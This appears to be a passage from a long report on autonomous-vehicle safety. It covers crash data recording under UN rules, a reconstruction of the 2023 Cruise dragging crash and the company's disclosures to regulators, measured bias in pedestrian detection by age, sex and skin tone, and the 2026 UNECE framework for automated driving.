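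A harder version of the test adds a hazard to the scene. Foutter and colleagues inserted fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and counted how often a model both named the hazard and responded to it. Alpamayo 1.5 did both in 4.6 percent of cases, and a model they had trained to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent did so in 7.6 percent. The difference is about five scenes instead of three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. None of the models had been trained on artificial images, which may have made the hazards harder to recognise.

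Developers need to repeat the test after every round of training. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning and found that the paths had often improved even where the written reasons were unchanged or worse.

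## Recording decisions so that a crash can be reconstructed

An engineer can erase a pedestrian from a scene and rerun the driving model only if someone has saved the scene, the model and its settings. In a car with no driver, the automated driving system "could be the only witness of a collision event", according to SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021). Designers therefore have to decide before any crash what the car will save and who will hold the copies.

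### What to store

| What to store | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Who or what was driving, with the time of each change | Whose actions to examine at each moment |
| Takeover requests and the response to them | Whether the driver had a fair chance to act |
| Detected objects, with their classes and predicted paths | How the software interpreted the scene |
| The planned path and the main alternatives | Whether the fault lay in the plan or in its execution |
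| Software version, map and settings | Which program to rerun |
| Questions to remote staff, their answers and their commands | Whether a person misdirected the car |
| Images and other sensor data | Whether the list of detected objects was right |

Uber's car logged each classification its software made, so the NTSB could show that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg. But a list of detected objects has no entry for a person the software missed, so investigators also need images to tell a missed pedestrian from an empty road. They need to know the software version too, because a later release may behave differently. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, followed a particular update.

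Industry guidance covers much of what a system should record for crash reconstruction. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2020) recommends 39 data elements, of which 25 are taken or adapted from older recording standards and 14 are new.

### Two kinds of recorder

Many ordinary cars already have an event data recorder (EDR). It holds the latest readings in temporary memory, overwrites them continuously, and saves them when a crash triggers it. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that the trigger is typically a crash severe enough to deploy the air bags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. A 2,000 kg car that hits an 80 kg person at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h, which is unlikely to deploy the air bags.

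The UN rule for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, also leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, the date and time, and information about the driver. A 2026 amendment, UNECE's *UN R160*, takes account of vehicles that either a person or an ADS can drive, but keeps those exclusions. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that from level 3 upwards an EDR cannot settle liability without a second recorder that shows who was in control.

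That second recorder is the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It continuously logs time-stamped entries and adds detailed measurements when an event triggers them. Chen and Hynd list the main entries: whether the ADS was driving, when it requested a takeover, whether it blocked a takeover it classified as unsafe, and when it detected a collision, a severe failure or the need for an emergency manoeuvre. In Great Britain, such a log could establish that the company authorised to answer for the vehicle is liable, rather than the person on board.

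An investigator needs the whole log, not just the entry for the moment of impact. Autopilot shut itself off just before the Key Largo crash, so the entry at impact would have shown only that a human was driving.

### The 2026 UN text

The UN's new rules for automated driving appear in Regulation 185 and in a parallel global technical regulation with different legal force. According to UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder must log each activation and deactivation of the system, each exit from the operational design domain and each fallback response. A triggering event such as a collision also starts a detailed recording that includes the vehicle's motion and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations, reports that the working group agreed on a definition of "detected objects" in February 2026.

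UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a set of amendments from May, requires the car to save images from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. The car therefore has to keep the latest 7 seconds of images in memory at all times.

This window would have covered the whole detection sequence in Tempe, which began 5.6 seconds before impact, but it is too short for some takeovers. A level 3 driver has ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, so if the car crashes at the end of that time, the images begin three seconds after the request. The log would still include the time of the request, but no image would show what prompted it. Britain's transport department showed the working group a crash investigated by the NTSB in which the first two stages of warning alone lasted 13 seconds.

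Recording after the event can also end too soon. If a car stops after a collision and moves off ten seconds later, the images will not show the second movement unless it triggers a new recording. The system should keep recording until the car has stopped and somebody has confirmed that it is safe to move.

A recorder triggered only by a collision will miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause one, such as the Waymo's passing of the school bus on East Oltorf Street. In March 2026 the working group was still discussing what counts as a near miss and what recording one would add to safety.

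Heavy vehicles pose a further problem, because a 40-tonne lorry that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 0.1 km/h. OICA and CLEPA, two industry associations, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and would trigger too many recordings. They favour a signal that the vehicle has detected a collision, supplemented by the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

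UNECE's outline of the guidance lists no internal model data, such as a neural network's intermediate results, the paths the planner rejected, their scores, or any language trace. A record of late braking would therefore look the same whether the planner had never considered steering round a pedestrian or had considered it and given it a poor score.

An engineer can reconstruct much of a car's decision by running the saved inputs through the same software again. She needs the camera images, any lidar and radar data the car used, whatever the model had stored from earlier moments, and the random choices it made. Even then, compression may alter the images enough to change the result, so it is safer to save the main alternatives and their scores when the car makes the decision.

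### Reconstructing the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

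Pulling over often makes sense after a minor collision because it clears the lane. But according to IoT World Today, the investigation report found that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

An investigator reconstructing a crash like this should first secure the data, before anyone restarts the car. That means copying the on-board storage, the company's uploaded files and the remote staff's logs, and preserving the software and map. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, lets anyone check later that nobody has altered the copy. Collecting every copy is worthwhile because one may disappear, as Tesla's server copy did after the Key Largo crash.

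The investigator can then establish who was in control. Nobody was driving from inside the taxi, so either the software decided to pull over or a remote worker told it to. The clocks in the car and the remote centre must be synchronised, because if one is two seconds out, a command sent after the car moved may appear to have caused the movement.

To replay the scene, the investigator feeds the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software without changing anything. If the simulated car does not pull over as the real one did, the replay is missing something, and she cannot rely on further tests until she finds it.

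Once the replay works, she changes one input at a time. She might correct the classification from a side impact to a frontal one, then restore the error and instead add the information that a person was under the car. If the car stays put in both tests, the misclassification was a cause, as the causal methods described earlier would also show, and so was the lack of information about where the pedestrian had gone.

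An investigator should name the cause in terms that somebody can act on. "The software let the car move after hitting a person without establishing where she was" identifies a rule that engineers can change. "The software misclassified the impact" is also accurate, but correcting only that error would leave the car free to drag someone after a different error.

Finally, someone with the authority to correct the rule should be responsible for doing so. A remote assistant cannot rewrite it, and an engineer may not be allowed to take the fleet off the road while she does. The person responsible should test the new software on this crash and on other crashes where pulling over is still right, such as a light scrape in a fast lane.

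### What Cruise showed regulators

Cruise had a good record of the crash, including a 45-second video with nine panes that showed the taxi pulling forward. On 3 October, it played or tried to play the video in meetings with officials. Connection problems "impeded or prevented" regulators from seeing the crucial part, and Cruise's staff "did not verbally point out these facts", according to the investigation report quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Fortune reported that Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian.

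California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, according to Self Drive News. It did so partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at the meeting the day after the crash, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them mentality" towards officials, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the oral briefings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report left out General Motors' internal discussions. He adds that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.

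The fines came later and were small. Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission a settlement in January 2024, and the commission eventually fined it $112,500. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. That admission concerned a written report, so it does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about the briefings.

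The total was about $2.1 million, but losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, the company cut 24 percent of its workforce, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Regulators depended on Cruise to show them the record, so better recording equipment would not have solved this problem. After any crash that injures someone, the company should have to send the regulator a complete copy of the record within a fixed time, with a hash and a written summary of every movement the vehicle made, so that officials do not have to rely on a video call.

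### Storage, privacy and access

Storage is a weak objection to short recordings. Suppose a car has eight cameras that each produce 10 megabits of compressed video a second. A 14-second recording takes up 140 megabytes, while a full day takes up 864 gigabytes. Saving five candidate paths of 64 points each, ten times a second, would add less than half a megabyte to the short recording. Keeping all the raw sensor data and a network's intermediate results would take far more space. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes one compromise, which is to choose how much to compress each piece of data by weighing its value against the cost of storing it.

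Manufacturers also have to pay for testing, secure storage and staff to handle requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supports adopting the UN's global text but complains that it lacks a detailed cost analysis, and warns that smaller companies could find the rules as a whole disproportionately expensive. These concerns are a good reason to phase in requirements, but they don't justify leaving out data that costs as little to record as the planned path.

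Privacy is a more serious concern, because images show bystanders who never agreed to be filmed, and a log of times and places reveals where someone has been. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the record of when the system was on or off available on the car's display, but restrict access to the times. The Alliance objects to making location data available there. A reasonable division would let a user see when she was responsible for driving, since she may need to defend herself, and reserve location and images for investigators. The short recording window around a collision also limits what anyone can learn about the rest of the trip.

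Carmakers also worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. The Alliance wants limits on disclosure and a rule that internal safety analyses can't be used as admissions in court. The second request has some merit, because engineers who expect to be sued may write less down. But that protection should not cover the crash record. An injured person has no other way to find out what the car detected, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* needed a hacker to recover the data.

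EU approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, offer a partial model for handling confidential design material. The manufacturer keeps the material but must make it available for inspection at the time of approval, and must preserve it for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. For crash investigations, the right to inspect it would also have to apply after approval.

The UN guidance requires companies to make the data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they store it in the car or elsewhere. Investigators therefore don't need to decode a proprietary format, but they still need permission to connect. The Alliance fairly complains that the global text gives access to "authorized entities" without defining them or specifying what legal process they must follow.

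Consumer Reports (2026) wants federal rules to preserve state and local authorities' access and to require crash reports to state whether the system had left its operational design domain, failed, requested a takeover or used remote help. The Cruise case supports giving access to more than one authority, since a state agency suspended the permits. City officials should receive the record of an injury crash on their streets at the same time as the federal regulator, though they do not need footage of every trip.

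## Finding, measuring and reducing discriminatory bias

A crash record can show that a car failed to detect a pedestrian, but not whether it misses people like her more often than others. To find that out, assessors have to compare how the system treats many people from different groups. Any gap they find may come from the training data, a later stage of the software, or the company's decision about where to run its cars.

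### Training images and labels

A detector learns to recognise people from images in which somebody has drawn a box around each pedestrian. If few of the images show wheelchair users, the detector gets little practice at detecting them, and its mistakes on them barely affect the total error that training reduces. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, separate these two effects. Their training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so errors on the larger group could count for up to 3.5 times as much. Collecting more images helps with the lack of examples, but engineers can correct the imbalance in how much each group's errors count just by changing how training counts them.

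Dataset labels can also make it impossible to find a gap in detection rates between groups. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) points out that well-known driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, don't separate pedestrians who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes from those who don't. A company that tests its detector on these labels can't calculate how often the detector misses wheelchair users, however many appear in the images.

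Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers using mobility aids in a Montréal car park and labelled over 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on some of the images. The best reached an average precision of 49.5 percent, a measure that accounts for both missed people and false detections. But the score also depends on how well a detector tells nine categories apart, such as someone pushing an empty wheelchair and someone pushing an occupied one, so it can't be used to work out how many wheelchair users a car would miss. The volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids, and the camera stood on a 4-metre pole. A test for cars would need to film people who normally use mobility aids, from the height of a car's cameras.

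### Skin tone, sex and age in pedestrian detection

Wilson and colleagues drew wide attention to skin tone in 2019. They tested eight pre-trained detectors on 487 people in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. Average precision was 59.2 percent for the 387 lighter-skinned people and 54.6 percent for the 100 darker-skinned people.

The gap depended on how closely the detector's box had to match the correct one. When the overlap had to be at least 75 percent of the two boxes' combined area, the scores were 67.1 percent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 percent for darker-skinned people. At 50 percent overlap, they were 92.0 and 91.4 percent. The detectors were about equally good at finding both groups but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. This could matter on the road, because a badly placed box can give the software the wrong position or distance. However,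 the researchers estimated that they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people to confirm a 5-point gap.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test, of eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. The table gives the average miss rate across the detectors, which is the share of people in the images whom a detector fails to detect.

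| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The age gap is by far the largest, and all eight detectors showed it. A gap of 20 points is too large to be explained by the small sample of children, though the images contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 24 leading detectors of an earlier generation, and every one also missed children more often than adults.

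By day, the detectors missed women about as often as men, but at night six of the eight missed women significantly more often. The average difference by skin tone was not significant, though three detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often than darker-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

This result is more consistent with that of Wilson and colleagues than it seems. Li and colleagues used skin-tone labels from the same dataset and counted a person as detected at just over 50 percent overlap, the level at which the gap Wilson and colleagues found had almost disappeared. Much of the confusion comes from an earlier version of Li and colleagues' study. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, appears to describe that version, and reports that two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, were about 30 percent less likely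 to detect darker-skinned people than lighter-skinned people. In the later version, both detectors missed darker-skinned people slightly less often, so it doesn't support citing the study as evidence of a large skin-tone gap.

### Body size, light and occlusion

A gap in detection between two groups may reflect the conditions in which the cameras filmed them. Children are also short, so they look small in an image, and detectors struggle with small objects. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes.

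A detector that needs pedestrians to be a minimum height in the image will detect children later than adults. With a typical lens (a focal length of 1,000 pixels), an adult 1.7 metres tall is 50 pixels high from 34 metres away, while a child 1.1 metres tall reaches 50 pixels only at 22 metres. If the detector needs 50 pixels, a car travelling at 50 km/h will detect the child almost a second later than it would the adult.

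Height therefore explains part of the age gap but doesn't justify it. An assessor should compare children and adults at equal distances, because comparing only those who look equally tall in the image would remove the disadvantage she is trying to measure. Li and colleagues left out anyone under 50 pixels tall, which excludes children at distances where adults still count, so their figures may understate the gap at a given distance.

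Light, weather and obstructions can distort comparisons between groups, because one group may happen to appear in harder scenes. *ICON$^2$* (2023) proposes that the assessor identify the conditions in which the detector does badly, check which of them correlate with group membership, and control for those before calling the remaining gap bias.

Such checks have given mixed results. When Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people, the skin-tone gap stayed at about 5 points. The gap also persisted in daylight but reversed at night, although the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

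In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) found that the skin-tone bias they measured in a detector could depend on which photographs they included. Across the full set, the detector generally did better on lighter-skinned people. When they kept only the photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on darker-skinned people by most measures. They then used a simulator so that they could change the pedestrian while keeping the weather constant. Sex and skin tone made little difference there, but small bodies were consistently harder to detect, except close to the car.

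Detectors can also miss people more often because of their posture or because something partly hides them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. A hidden joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The detectors also missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people in a walking stance. These gaps remained among people who appeared large in the image.

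Pose and occlusion are not protected characteristics, but their effects can differ by age and disability. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a child, and a person using a wheelchair does not have a walking stance. Assessors should test these combinations directly, including from the side, since people crossing in front of a car usually appear side-on. A large dataset of mostly standing and walking adults provides little evidence about them.

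The evidence for an age gap is strong, and size is probably a large part of the cause. The evidence on skin tone is too inconsistent to support a general claim in either direction.

### Research detectors and real cars

McGinnis (2020), in *New study finds AV tech less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians*, mentions the criticism that Wilson and colleagues did not use carmakers' own datasets. The same criticism applies to all these studies. A commercial driverless car may combine cameras with lidar and radar, track each person across many images, and learn from far more data, so a robotaxi does not necessarily miss 44 percent of children.

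The studies still identify weaknesses a company should look for in its own system. Their detectors are also closer to those used in practice than they may seem, since Li and colleagues chose YOLOX partly because Apollo, a Chinese driving platform, uses detectors from the same family. Adding lidar should help at night because it supplies its own light, but it may help less with children because fewer of its laser pulses hit a small child than an adult at the same distance. A company that thinks its cars detect every group equally well can show this by publishing miss rates for each group.

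### Prediction and planning

A car can detect someone correctly and still misjudge where she will go. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that prediction software models the unwritten rules of how people behave around each other. People who move differently from most of the training examples may then be at greater risk. Software that expects pedestrians to walk at 1.4 metres per second will predict that they cross a 7-metre road in 5 seconds, but an older person walking at 0.8 metres per second needs nearly 9. Uber's assumption that people cross at crosswalks was a similar mistake. An assessor can test for such errors by predicting where people in each group will be a few seconds later and comparing this with their actual positions.

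The planner may also treat people differently even when its prediction is correct. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32 percent longer than white pedestrians for human drivers to let them cross. A model that learns from human driving or writing could pick up the same bias.

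To test this, the researchers took 3,157 written descriptions of street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a detail about the pedestrian, such as sex, religion or disability, and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92 percent of scenes when the text didn't mention the pedestrian's sex, but in only 61 percent when it described a woman. It stopped in 10 percent when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95 percent of scenes with a paralysed pedestrian and in at least 99.6 percent for every other disability group. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and some of its statistically significant differences were as small as half a percentage point.

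The models may have taken "paralysed" to mean that the person couldn't be crossing, which would be more a misunderstanding than a prejudice, but just as dangerous. The test also differs from real driving, because nobody had trained these models to drive and a car's camera doesn't provide a written description of a pedestrian's religion.

The researchers' image tests are closer to driving but harder to interpret. The models had to guess each pedestrian's characteristics, and their typical stopping rates were only 1 to 30 percent, even in scenes where they had already judged that the pedestrian needed the car to stop. Models this unreliable shouldn't decide when a car yields to anyone. The text test is still a good way to check a better model, because it changes only the pedestrian's description.

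Commercial motives can produce bias even when the data contains no prejudice. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, warn that companies may design software for profit at the expense of public safety. Such software could favour passengers over cyclists. Planners that limit how unequally risk is distributed, such as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, can counter this, but only if they estimate each person's risk accurately.

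### Drivers and passengers

Driver-monitoring software uses camera images to estimate where a driver is looking and whether she is awake. Software that measures sleepiness by how far the eyelids are open may misclassify people with naturally narrow eyes as drowsy, and glasses can hide the eyes altogether. Wilson and colleagues cite as a warning the finding that commercial software for guessing people's sex from their faces was much less accurate for women with darker skin. This is a reason to test driver monitoring on each group, but it isn't evidence that driver monitoring is biased, because the task is different.

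Such a test should report false alarms and missed drowsiness separately. A false alarm distracts an attentive driver and may lock her out of the feature, while a missed case endangers the drowsy driver and everyone around her.

Bias can also affect who gets to use a driverless service. A company that starts in wealthy, well-mapped districts benefits their residents first, while people just outside may share the road with its cars but be unable to hail one. The fleet then collects most of its data in those districts, which can make the software better there and expansion elsewhere less attractive. An assessor should therefore compare safety, coverage, waiting times and refused trips between neighbourhoods. *ICON$^2$* used neighbourhood income in New York driving data to test its method, so it is feasible to compare detection between richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

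Some people can't use a service even where it operates. A vehicle that carries wheelchair users has to accommodate chairs of many shapes, but existing datasets record only that a wheelchair is present. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 test images labelled by type of wheelchair. Their image classifiers did well on clear pictures but worse on heavily blurred ones. A vehicle that relies on such a classifier needs another way to let the passenger board when the picture is poor.

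### Measuring a gap

The simplest measure is the difference in miss rates. Suppose a detector misses 8 percent of group A and 12 percent of group B. The gap is 4 points, and its standard error, which describes how much the result would vary between samples, is:

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ n + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people tested in each group. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval.

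| People per group | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1.4 to 6.6 |
| 100 | 4 points | −4.3 to 12.3 |

If the test included 1,000 people in each group, the detector almost certainly does worse on group B. If it included 100 per group, the interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 12 points. A company that tests 100 people per group and reports "no significant bias" has very little evidence that the detector is unbiased. It would need about 880 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap as large as the observed one.

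The results for rain can be misread in the same way. Li and colleagues report that three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer showed a significant age bias in rainy images. But the average gap across all eight detectors was almost the same in the rain (21.6 points) as in the dry (21.3 points). The loss of significance probably reflects a smaller sample, since the miss rates for children in the rain are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests that there were only about 20 children.

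Assessors should report each group's miss rate alongside the gap. In the same study, the detector with the smallest age gap, at 12.7 points, missed half of all children. Another missed only 27 percent of children despite a gap of 21.4 points, so it would be the safer choice for them. The same problem appeared in the simulator used by Pathiraja and colleagues, where the largest gap between body sizes fell from 9.5 points in clear air to 5.0 in the thickest fog as detection got worse overall.

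Miss rates also depend on the confidence threshold, the minimum score at which the software counts a detection. One detector tested by Khoshkdahan and colleagues missed 6 percent of people when every detection counted and 62 percent when the threshold was 75 percent. A test is therefore informative only if it uses the same threshold as the car.

### From missed frames to collisions

A car uses a series of images, so the difference in detection distance is often more useful than a comparison based on single images. The assessor records how far away each person is when the car first detects them reliably, then compares the groups. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so if it detects someone half a second later, it has travelled 6.9 metres closer to them.

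A half-second delay in detecting a pedestrian can determine whether a car hits her. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 20.7 metres. If it detects her 22 metres away, it stops just in time. If it detects her half a second later, at 15.1 metres, it hits her at about 32 km/h.

When a detector misses a pedestrian in one image, it is likely to miss them in the next, because the cause, such as a dark coat or a parked car, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, a detector with a 12 percent miss rate would miss someone in five successive images only about once in 40,000 times. If each miss is followed by another 80 percent of the time, the chance of five in a row is 4.9 percent. Assessors should therefore count how long each person goes undetected instead of multiplying the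 miss rates of single images. For the same reason, treating a thousand images of one pedestrian as images of a thousand people makes the uncertainty interval for the miss rate far too narrow.

Collision risk matters most because it includes everything the car does after detection, but it is also the hardest measure to compare between groups. If a fleet hits one group once per 100,000 encounters and another 1.5 times per 100,000, an assessor would need nearly 8 million encounters with each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Simulation is more practical because the assessor can repeat each scene with a different pedestrian and compare collision rates and impact speeds. However, the results are limited by the pedestrian models available, and Pathiraja and colleagues had only 50 to choose from.

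The assessor should also decide whether to count risk per encounter or per resident. A fleet can pose the same risk to everyone in each encounter and still put the residents of one neighbourhood at greater risk by driving there more often.

### Comparing remedies

Few remedies have been measured for both their effect on a gap and their side effects. The last row is calculated from the stopping example, and the others are experimental results.

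| Remedy | Effect | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on pedestrian images | Extra misses when an ankle is hidden fell from about 33 to 21 points | Gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points |
| Tripling the weight of darker-skinned people in training | Skin-tone gap in average precision fell from 2.8 to 1.9 points | Both groups improved, but the sample was small |
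| Accepting every detection, however uncertain | Gap between standing and walking stances fell from 12.1 to 4.6 points | More false alarms |
| Adding a thermal camera | Night-time average precision rose from 49.9 to 53.3 percent | No breakdown by group |
| Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h | Stopping distance falls from 20.7 to 14.4 metres | 18 seconds longer per kilometre |

Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a detector further on extra images of pedestrians in general, so their experiment did not test data targeted at one neglected group. The detector got better at finding people whose legs were hidden, but relatively worse at finding people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. Developers therefore have to measure every group again after retraining. Targeted images of children and wheelchair users are still the obvious remedy when training data lacks examples of them, as long as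 developers test on different people from those they train on.

Reweighting avoids the cost of collecting new images, and Wilson and colleagues found that it improved results for lighter-skinned people too. But it can't make up for having very few images of some people, and even a weight of ten left most of the gap.

Lowering the required confidence reduces misses for everyone, and in the table's example, from Khoshkdahan and colleagues, it also narrowed the gap. But a car that accepted every detection would brake constantly for things that aren't there, and sudden braking can cause crashes. Lowering the required confidence moderately near schools might be worth a few false alarms.

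Thermal cameras detect body heat, so they could help at night, when Li and colleagues found that detectors missed more women and children. The improvement in the table, from *VALISENS* (2025), is modest, and without results by group, nobody can tell whether it narrowed any gap. Yoldas and colleagues cite evidence that detectors combining thermal and ordinary images generalise poorly when their training data is unbalanced, so a new sensor needs its own fairness test.

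Lower speed is the most dependable remedy in the short term. At 40 km/h, the car in the example would stop even for the pedestrian it detects at 15.1 metres. Slowing down protects people whatever the reason for the late detection, and it doesn't require the car to identify which group anyone belongs to. It makes journeys longer and may frustrate drivers behind, so it makes most sense in the dark, in heavy rain and where children are likely.

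### The privacy cost of labels

To compare groups, an assessor needs to know who belongs to them, but most pedestrians in street images never agreed to have strangers record their apparent sex or skin tone. These labels are also guesses. Wilson and colleagues found that even the same annotator labelled small images inconsistently, so they kept only people who appeared large. Disability, religion and ethnicity are even harder to judge from a photograph, and a wrong guess can offend the person as well as distort the results.

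Developers can reduce the intrusion by labelling only a test set, blurring faces and storing the labels separately from times and locations. Ahmed and colleagues blurred the faces in their wheelchair images. Volunteers can consent and describe themselves, which is better than having labellers guess, but they should include real members of the group. Developers can also use depth images, which record shape and distance. These can show a wheelchair without a recognisable face, but they can't show skin tone. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an indoor dataset of over 17,000 images that uses depth images partly to protect privacy.

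Often the assessor can label a physical feature instead of an identity. Khoshkdahan and colleagues calculated posture automatically from the positions of people's joints, and a developer could do the same for height. These labels may be enough to find out why a car detects children late. They aren't enough to detect bias related to skin tone, so refusing to collect any sensitive labels would protect privacy but leave some bias undetected. A small test set of people who have consented is a reasonable compromise, though the EU AI Act's data rules may affect how a developer handles it.

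### Which gaps count as discrimination

A gap in performance between groups can be discriminatory even if nobody intended it and there is a good explanation for it. For example, knowing that a system detects children less reliably because they are small helps engineers decide what to work on, but the children are still in the same danger.

A gap between groups matters when it is larger than chance would explain, persists in comparable conditions and reduces someone's margin of safety. A gap of half a point in a test of millions may be real but have no effect on when the car brakes. A gap that matters becomes hard to defend when the company knew about it, or should have, and could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. The same standard should apply to the detectors that missed more lighter-skinned people, because majority groups can be disadvantaged too.

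Thresholds from other fields may not suit driving, where it makes more sense for safety to compare how often groups are missed than how often they are detected. Li and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American anti-discrimination law that is best known from hiring. It treats a group's success rate as suspect if it is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. Applied to detection, it would flag the average results for children, whose detection rate was 74 percent of the adults' rate. But it would pass a car that detected 99 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, even though the car missed the second group 20 times as often.

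A driving standard should also set a minimum level of performance that applies to every group. IEEE 7003, a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias, can help a company organise this work, but somebody still has to choose the minimum. One defensible choice is to require the car to detect people in every group, nearly always, from farther away than its stopping distance. If it can't yet do that for a child at night, it should drive more slowly until it can.

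## What binding rules require

A manufacturer can choose its own minimum standard for detecting a child at night unless the law sets one. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted a framework for levels 3 to 5, the broadest attempt at common rules for ADS. Official and legal summaries of the framework cover the handover of control in some detail but contain little on explanation and nothing on unequal risk.

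### One framework under two treaties

The forum adopted the requirements in two forms because countries regulate vehicles in two ways. The 1958 Agreement suits places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 185, which falls under this treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement includes the United States, Canada and China, and its counterpart to Regulation 185 is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that No. 26 is a model text with no force in a country until that country writes it into domestic law.

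Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the Regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected wait before entry into force as roughly one month, which is too short. Even after the Regulation takes effect, each country will still decide whether to allow driverless cars on public roads, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

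### Proving that the car is safe enough

Vehicle rules often prescribe a test and a pass mark. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the 2026 texts rely less on such tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring after sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks over the whole life of its ADS. It must pass an audit and cover suppliers and software developers. Such an audit would probably have caught Uber's lack of a corporate safety plan. Of the framework's requirements, this one comes closest to the tracing condition, but a company can have complete paperwork and still employ nobody who both understands the car and accepts responsibility for it.

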